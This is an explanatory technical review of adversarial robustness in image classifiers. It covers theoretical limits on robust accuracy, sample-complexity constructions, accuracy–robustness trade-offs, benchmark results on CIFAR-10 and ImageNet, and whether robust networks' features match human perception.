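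A bound of zero on a finite sample does not guarantee zero on the full distribution, because a sample overestimates the gap between classes. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) partly corrects for this by replacing each image with many slightly noisy copies, which raises the minimum error. The result depends on the amount of noise, and nobody knows how much would match real photographs.

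With more than two classes, pairs are not the whole story. Suppose that three equally likely images belong to three different classes. If all three balls share a point, the adversary can turn every image into that point, and no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of one third. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, a classifier can choose at random between the two possible labels in each overlap and reach one half. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, express the general case as a linear program:

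$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every colliding set } e$$

Here p_v is the probability of image v, and q_v is the probability that the classifier labels v correctly after the worst change. A colliding set contains images from different classes whose balls all share a point. A single image also counts as a colliding set. The maximum is the best possible robust accuracy.

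The number of colliding sets grows very quickly, but Dai and colleagues found that they could ignore most of them. On the CIFAR-10 training set at a Euclidean budget of 3, there were 3 million colliding triples and 10 million colliding sets of four, and none of them changed the bound from pairs alone. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) uses the same shortcut in its algorithms for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

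Trained networks did much worse than these limits allow. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES could not get its error much below 0.6 at a budget where the best possible error was close to zero. Larger architectures helped only slightly, and only at small budgets. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to fit the training images. Together with the figures from Yang and colleagues, this suggests that networks fit their training images at the usual small budgets but fail on new ones, while at large Euclidean budgets they fail to fit even the training images.

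Dai and colleagues also looked at certified models, which come with a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. The best one for CIFAR-10 had an error of 0.6 at a Euclidean budget of 1, where the bound is zero. Part of this difference may arise because the proof can fail for an image whose label no attack within the budget could change.

### The best networks in 2026

Bunzel collected results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack. The leaders are:

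| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) reported AutoAttack results for four strong ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. The best, Swin-L with 197 million parameters, reached 62.3%, which is indistinguishable from the leaderboard's figure with so few images. A ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters reached 42.2%. The leaderboard does not include the highest ImageNet result, which came from a far larger network trained on a web-scale image collection and beat the max-norm record of the time by 11.4 points.

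On CIFAR-10, the leading network still fails on 24.7% of test images at a perturbation budget where the measured gaps between classes would permit a perfect score. Some of those failures may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images it got wrong.

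Even when the classes are well separated, an attacked photograph may be far, pixel by pixel, from every image of another class and still no longer look like its label to a person. The transport bounds assume that the original label remains correct, so they count such an image as one that a classifier could get right. The 2024 work also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with network and training set size, and found a limit below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts that limit at about 90%, partly because of such invalid images. If that estimate is right, the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is about 15 points below the limit.

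## Why a robust classifier can exist and be hard to learn

On CIFAR-10, the measured gaps between classes are wide enough to allow a perfect classifier at the usual perturbation budget. Yet adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on about nine in ten of their training images and fewer than half of new ones. Prach and Lampert (2024) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the networks have too little training data. They constructed learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is trivial to find, but no method can find a robust one without an enormous number of examples.

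### A tiny coordinate that gives the label away

Each input in the construction has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify one corner of a cube. A fixed rule φ gives every corner a label, +1 or −1, and these labels need not follow any pattern. The last coordinate is s·φ(corner), where s is a tiny positive number such as 0.01, so its sign is the label.

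A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right on clean data, but an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can set that coordinate to zero, leaving the classifier unable to determine the label. A robust classifier also exists, which rounds each of the large coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label of the resulting corner. No change shorter than 1 can alter the rounding, so this classifier withstands perturbations almost a hundred times as long as the one that defeats the linear classifier, but constructing it requires knowing φ.

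Suppose that a learner sees n examples and that the adversary then sets the last coordinate of every test input to zero. The learner's classifier now has only the corner to work with. If the corner appeared in the training data, assume that the classifier gets it right. If it did not, the training labels contain no information about its label, because φ was drawn at random from all possible rules, so the classifier is right half the time. The n examples cover at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, so on average

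$$\text{robust error}\;\ge\;\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{\,d-1}}\right)$$

Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that gives 23 dimensions and a cube with about 4.2 million corners. The training data cover at most 1.2% of the corners, so the robust error is at least 49.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The proof allows any learning method and unlimited computing power, but it averages over all rules. A learner that prefers simple rules will do well if φ is simple, for instance if the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The labels of photographs surely follow some pattern, so the theorem doesn't determine how much data is needed to learn them. It does show that a robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists and accurate ones are easy to learn. Human vision seems to show that robust image classifiers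 exist, but that doesn't guarantee they can be learned.

Li and colleagues used a very similar arrangement to show that a robust network may have to be huge. Here the obstacle is the number of examples, whatever the network's size.

The result is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, in which the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. The theorem applies only to families of classifiers that contain a robust one. Linear classifiers in 23 dimensions have a VC dimension of only 24, but for almost every φ none of them is robust. The family of all lookup tables on the corners does contain a robust classifier, but its VC dimension is 4.2 million. Proportional growth is a recent discovery. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes the bounds known at the time as exponential in the VC dimension.

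### How many examples are enough

In this construction, a learner that memorises corners has seen half of them after about 2.9 million examples, which gives a robust accuracy of 75%. It has seen 99% of them after about 19 million.

Prach and Lampert also prove a general upper bound for the max norm. Suppose the data lie in the cube of possible images, with values from 0 to 1, and some classifier withstands every perturbation up to r. Then the reach is at least r. By the earlier guarantee, nearest neighbour withstands perturbations of up to r/2, apart from ties, at any test point within r of a training point.

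To find out how often a test point has such a neighbour, they divide the cube into N boxes with sides of at most r. Any two points in the same box are within r of each other. A box that holds a share p of the data gets no training point with probability at most e^(−np), and p·e^(−np) is never more than 1/(en). Adding up the boxes gives

$$\Pr[\text{no training point in the test point's box}]\;\le\;\frac{N}{e\,n}$$

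This is below 1% when n is at least 37N. Covering the whole cube takes N = ⌈1/r⌉^d boxes, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 37N grows exponentially with the input dimension d. If r is 0.106, half the smallest gap measured in CIFAR-10, 37N is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples.

The bounds of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell depend instead on the dimension k of the data manifold. The proof above reaches the same conclusion if we sum only over boxes that contain data, since empty boxes contribute nothing. A k-dimensional manifold occupies roughly vol(M)/rᵏ boxes, where vol(M) is its length, area or volume.

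A bound that grows exponentially only in k can still contain a factor that is exponential in d, because vol(M) can be that large if the data spread throughout the space. This is the case for the cube's corners. They are isolated points, a manifold of dimension zero, so vol(M) is the number of corners, and learning their labels takes millions of examples.

Prach and Lampert estimated the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 from how the Euclidean distance between a test image and its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. If the data fill d* dimensions, this distance falls as n^(−1/d*) for n training images, and their measurements give a d* of about 28. Halving the distance would then take 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as many images, and reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. The estimate extrapolates from at most 50,000 images, and the data could have a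 different dimension at finer scales, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to collect enough images.

A learner may be unable to find a robust classifier efficiently even when it has enough examples to identify one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find the classifier. These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as training by gradient descent roughly does. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* has a related lower bound for learners that get candidate classifiers by querying an oracle, a subroutine that returns classifiers from a given family. For some families of VC dimension v, these learners need at least 2^(v+1) − 1 queries, however large the training set. With v = 20, that is about two million queries.

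### A milder gap with a simple rule

An earlier paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), shows a much smaller gap on much simpler data. Two classes form round clouds centred on θ and −θ, where θ has d coordinates of typical size 1. Each point is its class's centre plus random noise in every coordinate, with a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), up to a constant. For 3,072 dimensions this is about 7, so any single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, but all the coordinates together identify it reliably.

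One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a linear classifier whose weights are the example multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, has an error of at most 1%.

The same classifier is easy to attack in the max norm because its weights are mostly noise. Their average absolute size is about σ, so an adversary who moves every coordinate by ε against its weight changes the score by about ε·d·σ. The true signal contributes only about d. The attack therefore succeeds once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n, so robustness at a given ε requires

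$$n\;\approx\;\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\;\approx\;\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that any algorithm's robust error stays close to one half if n is smaller than this by a factor of about log d. The adversary in their proof uses one perturbation for each class, and can compute it from the training data without knowing which algorithm the learner used. In this model, at least, adversarial examples carry over from one classifier to another because the classifiers all lack the same information.

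For 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, far less than the millions of corners. The two differ because a point from a cloud gives some information about every coordinate of θ, while a point on Prach and Lampert's cube gives the label of only one corner.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data on the corners of a cube. The two classes have opposite corners, and each coordinate of a data point agrees with its class corner slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the adversary's changes, and one example is enough again. Rounding works here because the rule behind the labels is just a vote among the coordinates. It also removes the changes to the large coordinates on Prach and Lampert's cube, but there the learner still has to find the rule.

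MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and adding a fixed layer that rounds each pixel to one or the other greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. The same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how much data robustness needs in general, which is a reason for caution about the large gain from Voronoi training on MNIST.

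More data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for simple models of the same two kinds in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, and worked out when extra data begins to shrink the gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies the robust model's clean accuracy directly and finds that more data can improve it, reduce it, or reduce it for a while before improving it.

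### Robust accuracy against the size of the training set

Prach and Lampert mostly used 1-Lipschitz networks for their image experiments. The layers of these networks are built so that the output never moves farther than the input does. As Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), this gives a proof of robustness with almost no extra computation. If an adversary moves the input a distance t, the gap between the two highest class scores shrinks by at most √2·t. A gap of 0.2 therefore guarantees that no Euclidean change up to 0.141, or 36/255, alters the label. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly with such a guarantee. It never overestimates robust accuracy, as tests with weak attacks can. The radius of 36/255 is less than a third of the usual Euclidean budget.

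Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over smaller subsets to keep the total amount of training equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Training longer on the same data helped much less, and the benefit faded.

Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, follows the same S-shaped curve. It stays near chance with very little data, as on CIFAR-100, then rises steadily with each doubling of the data and levels off as it nears 100%, as on MNIST. With long enough training, convolutional networks, whose design suits images, did hardly better than fully connected ones, whereas the difference is large in ordinary classification.

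They suggest two reasons why accuracy rises steadily with each doubling of the training set. If the answer for a test image depends on its few nearest training images, the n-th image added has a chance of about 1/n of being among them, so each doubling adds about the same number of useful images. Accuracy may instead depend on the distance to the nearest training image, which also fell by about the same amount with each doubling in their measurements. Either explanation would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often on images far from the training data.

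### Useful directions with almost no variance

Photographs have something similar to the cube's tiny coordinate. Prach and Lampert sorted the 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on only some of those directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
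|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The directions from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone labels 85% of new images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network did no better than chance, even on its training images. Combining these directions with the first 16 gives data that behave rather like the cube, with strong features that generalise badly and weak features that generalise well but that the robust network could not use.

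An ordinary network reached 39% accuracy even on the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance. A robust classifier has almost no room to separate images along these directions. The pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two typical images differ by only about 0.28 along them, and an adversary who moves each image by 36/255 can close that gap.

Two typical images differ by about 2.8 in directions 513 to 3,072, ten times the distance the adversary can cover, so the same arithmetic does not explain the failure there. Some pairs, such as two very smooth images, will be much closer, but the small variance alone doesn't make a robust fit impossible. The 9% may be partly due to the network or its training.

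Something similar seems to happen inside trained networks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and kept only the strongest directions in its final representation. The network needed 14 directions to recover 99% of its clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was highest with 9 and fell as they added more. They suggest that adversarial perturbations act disproportionately through the weaker directions.

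### Networks that fit the training set and fail on new images

Prach and Lampert then tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to be robust. They trained two of them for 3,000 passes over the training images, which they left unaltered, using a loss that required a large gap between scores. The fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert point out that this shows only that the networks can fit 50,000 images, and that a much larger training set might need a larger network.

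The architecture does not prevent ordinary generalisation either. One design, trained with a loss that has an adjustable setting, had 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at one value of the setting, and 76.8% and 61.7% at another. No setting gave good results on both measures.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main factor. Later results on the same 50,000 images suggest that network design matters more than this implies. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a 1-Lipschitz network with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without extra data and reached a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255. That is 11 points above Prach and Lampert's best figure in the table. By their rule of 5 points per doubling, a gain that large would take more than two doublings of the data.

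### What extra images have achieved

Additional images need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Measuring instability requires no labels. In the cube example, unlabelled corners help because the tiny coordinate gives their labels, but the learner still needs those corners in its training data.

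Since 2021 the extra images have mostly come from generative models. Huang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, all using extra images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, whose record network also had a larger training budget. The numbers after each Wide ResNet are its depth and width.

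| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | Wide ResNet 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first million images added almost 9 points, or about 2 per doubling of the training set. Going from 1 to 20 million images with the same network added 3.4 points, or 0.8 per doubling, even though the larger run also trained three times as long. Prach and Lampert measured a much larger gain of 5 points per doubling, but for a different norm, a smaller radius and much less data.

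The diffusion model that generated the 1, 20 and 50 million images was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the whole procedure, including the generator, is a learning algorithm that sees 50,000 photographs. Prach and Lampert's proof covers every algorithm, so such a procedure could not help on their cube. On photographs, combined with larger networks, it raised robust accuracy by more than 15 points. The photographs must therefore contain much more usable information than ordinary adversarial training extracts from them, and their labels are far from arbitrary.

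Huang and colleagues also used the generator during adversarial training, by pushing the classifier's internal representation towards that of the frozen diffusion model. This raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% without any generated images, and raised a vision transformer's from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million generated images. On ImageNet at 4/255, 4 million generated images improved a pretrained ConvNeXt network from 49.40% to 54.34%, and aligning the representations added another 2 points.

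Generated training images also improve certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging their CIFAR-10 network on real images alone eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to the small training set. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of their 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2%, and a network twice that size reached 81.7%. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose from 44.1% to 51.2%, and the larger network reached 55.2%. These gains draw on some outside information because, according to Prach and Lampert, the team that produced the generated CIFAR-10 images had filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

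Training on extra data of this kind takes a lot of computation. The work behind the 73.71% network estimates that matching human performance on CIFAR-10, about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹.

Real images help as well, but the evidence is for a different kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric masks, blurring and changes of artistic style. They could change an image by any amount but had no access to the network. On average, ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point drop. These effects are hard to separate because the larger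 models had often also trained on more data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Its carefully selected training set was about 155 times smaller than that of the SigLIP models, which were nearly as robust.

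## What robustness costs and what it buys

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison is less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the max-norm change needed to fool a model falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. A pattern among existing models cannot show that higher accuracy requires lower robustness, but this is provably true for some artificial problems.

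### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues give each input a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√d. With d = 3,072, η is only 0.054, so any one of these coordinates barely helps predict the label. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

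An adversary who may change every coordinate by 2η, here 0.108, can move the mean of the weak coordinates from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the classifier that averages them is right less than 1% of the time. No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of the first coordinate, but a classifier that uses it alone is only 95% accurate.

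No classifier can combine the two advantages. Consider an input whose first coordinate points to +1 while the others point to −1. On clean data, 5% of the −1 inputs look like this. Under attack, 95% of the +1 inputs do. A classifier that labels such inputs +1 gets the attacked ones right and the clean ones wrong, so each percentage point of clean error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if e is the clean error,

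$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95, a clean error of 1% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and an error of 4% limits it to 76%. More data cannot raise these limits, because the bound holds even when the distribution is known exactly. On Prach and Lampert's cube, by contrast, a perfect robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is learning it.

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean digits than normally trained ones, probably because the adversarial examples acted as extra training data. The advantage faded as the training set grew. On the full data sets, training against stronger adversaries lowered clean accuracy.

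### Whether the classes touch

The classes in this construction overlap because a normal random number can take any value, so the same input can carry either label. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in image benchmarks lie several perturbation budgets apart, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods and conclude that results on well-curated benchmarks cannot show that the trade-off is inevitable.

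Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, ordinary networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and robust training stops networks from using those features. Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this argument, since an ordinary network could classify well from directions with almost no variance and a robust one could not.

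A theorem from November 2026 covers both cases. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier f with the best possible classifier on clean data. The ordinary excess risk, ℰ₀, is how much more often f is wrong on clean data than that classifier. The adversarial excess risk, ℰᵣ, is how much more often f is wrong under attacks of Euclidean size r than the best classifier is on clean data. The boundary susceptibility, Bᵣ, is the probability that f changes its label somewhere within distance r of a random input. They prove that

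$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal E_r(f)\;\le\;\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)$$

The proof considers one input at a time. If f gives the same label everywhere within r of the input, the adversary cannot change the label, and the input adds the same amount to both excess risks. If f gives both labels there, the adversary can always cause an error, whatever the true label is. The best classifier errs on such an input at most half the time, so the excess adversarial risk there is between ½ and 1.

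The formula holds for every classifier and every distribution. If the gap between the classes is wider than 2r, a boundary midway through the gap has no data within r of it, and both terms are zero. If the classes touch, the boundary has to run through data, and reducing one term can increase the other.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Label A has a probability of 60% everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where label B has a probability of 60%. The best classifier on clean data answers B in this strip. An adversary that can move each input by up to r = 0.05 can make this classifier answer wrongly on every input from 0.45 to 0.57, which adds 7.2 percentage points to its error. A classifier that always answers A has only 0.4 points more error on clean data, and the adversary cannot increase its error.

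Zhang and colleagues derive the best exchange rate when the label probabilities vary smoothly. Let b be the largest ordinary excess risk that a classifier may have. In one of their cases, the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of inputs whose probability is within t of ½ is at most proportional to √t. The unavoidable contribution of the attack is then, up to constant factors,

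$$\begin{cases}\sqrt r & \text{if } b\le r^{3/2}\\ r\,b^{-1/3} & \text{if } r^{3/2}<b\le r^{3/4}\\ r^{3/4} & \text{if } b>r^{3/4}\end{cases}$$

At r = 0.01, relaxing b from 0.001 to 0.032 reduces the attack's contribution from 0.1 to 0.032. Relaxing b beyond that brings no further improvement. The constants are unknown, so these numbers show only the shape of the curve.

The conflict can also be mild. With one-dimensional inputs, n training examples and r = 1/√n, the best achievable adversarial excess risk shrinks as n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also learn at the best possible rate on clean data, this risk shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The ratio of these rates, n^(1/24), grows without limit, but at n = 50,000 it is about 1.6.

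These rates assume that the data fill the whole cube of possible inputs, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the data lie on thin manifolds. The first assumption suits a few medical measurements better than photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested their smoothing method on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements. Its error averaged 6.4% over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% for adversarial training and 8.9% for a vote among nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning.

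For photographs, the evidence so far favours Yang and colleagues. Generated training images and larger networks raised both robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which could not have happened if the earlier networks had already reached an unavoidable limit. Outside curated benchmarks, the classes may well touch, for instance where a photograph could show either a dog or a wolf.

### When the label should change

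Robust accuracy counts any change in the predicted label within the perturbation budget as an error, which is right only if the perturbation leaves the content of the image unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for perturbations within the usual MNIST budgets that turn one digit into another for human viewers.

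Their program slightly rotated or shifted training digits from other classes to find the closest match to a test digit. It then used the match to alter the test digit, up to the full budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Max-norm budget | Program | By hand |
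|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network that keeps its original answer on these images is wrong by human standards. The most striking case is a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the program's images at that budget but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees a constant label in a region where people see more than one digit.

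More robust networks did worse on this test. On images where a change within a budget of 0.3 had altered people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

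Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had noticed the same problem in 2018. One of their attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier turned a 0 into an image that, in their judgement, most people would call an 8. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified it as a 0, with a confidence of 0.91. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that this is as much an error as being fooled, and took it as evidence that the nearest-neighbour classifier's decision boundary is closer to the one people draw.

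Adversarial training with Voronoi constraints can also teach a network to keep the original label on images that people would read as a different digit, because the Voronoi cell of a typical MNIST digit allows changes of almost 0.5 to every pixel.

This weakens the main result for Voronoi training, the 76.3% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. If 88% of digits can be changed within that budget so that people see a different digit, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 12%. The two figures imply that at least 64% of digits survived the attacks on the Voronoi network even though some image within the budget looks like another digit. Either the network gives that image the old label, which people would call a mistake, or it changes its answer and the attacks missed it. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, but the true share would have to be far lower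 to remove the conflict. The same objection applies less strongly at 0.3, where a classifier that agreed with people could score no more than about 74%.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why such excessive robustness does not show up as errors on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so simple features predict the label better than they would for handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly predictive of an 8, even after changes of 0.4. Adding rotations and shifts to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

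A better distance would also solve the problem, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, since a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never be wrong.

### Attacked photographs that people misread

For photographs, pixel distances match what people see even less well. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph using a change of Euclidean length 19, while a random change of the same length was imperceptible. A network robust to all changes of that length would have to label the altered photograph a goldfinch.

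Some evidence suggests that on CIFAR-10, max-norm changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and changes of 32/255 can move an image from one class to another. Networks are not yet robust enough for this to matter much. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training gave a small network a robust accuracy of about 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, where random guessing would give 10%.

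Even at the standard budget of 8/255, attacks change the apparent class of some images. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and then the clean versions. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images, and the team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right or if one person did so with high confidence.

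By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the network did.

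The human benchmark is weak because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team, and their scores depend on guessing habits and on how long they looked. The study can also underestimate the problem, because the attacks were designed to fool the network. A search aimed at people, like the one on MNIST, might find label-changing versions of many more photographs. But by the team's figures, invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures, so most of the remaining gap is a real weakness of the network.

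### Features that people recognise

Robust training also changes what a network responds to. Tsipras and colleagues mapped the loss gradient at each pixel. The maps look like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks they highlight edges and other visible parts of the object. Large attacks on robust networks also produced images that looked like the wrong class.

Some image generators follow a classifier's gradient to push a picture towards a chosen class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier for this. It cites work showing that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so they need not point towards anything meaningful. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because it attacks the classifier along them.

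The strongest evidence comes from experiments on people and animals. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed in 2023 that image changes small in Euclidean distance can alter what people see in ImageNet photographs, and that the effect is stronger when the attacked network was robustly trained. Reznik and colleagues list several studies in which images designed with robust networks changed the responses of neurons in monkeys. In one of them, Prince and colleagues found in 2026 that robust networks gave stronger control over these responses than ordinary ones.

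Robust features can also help with new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones after further training on other image datasets, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. For each image, they took two of four robust ImageNet networks and two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten answers for each of 1,008 images. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85–87% of the time. On the images made with them, the networks predicted it only 48.6–51.3% of the time.

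The design largely guarantees that last result. Exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given answer, so the four networks must average about 50%, however good they are. Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer measure. On the same images, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The gap is clear, but it was measured on images chosen because robust networks disagreed about them. All the networks had robust training, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary networks would do worse. An earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte suggests that they would. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary and a robust network classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

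Salvatore and colleagues also found little benefit from robustness. They compared the main directions in which natural images vary with those of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. They generated the confidently classified images from random noise, so robust training may make a network's responses more meaningful near real photographs but hardly more meaningful elsewhere.

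### Attackers who ignore the budget

Security is the usual practical reason for wanting robust classifiers. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter doesn't need to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They can rotate the picture, crop it or cover part of it, as long as it still serves its purpose. A small perturbation budget models an attacker who must also hide the change from people.

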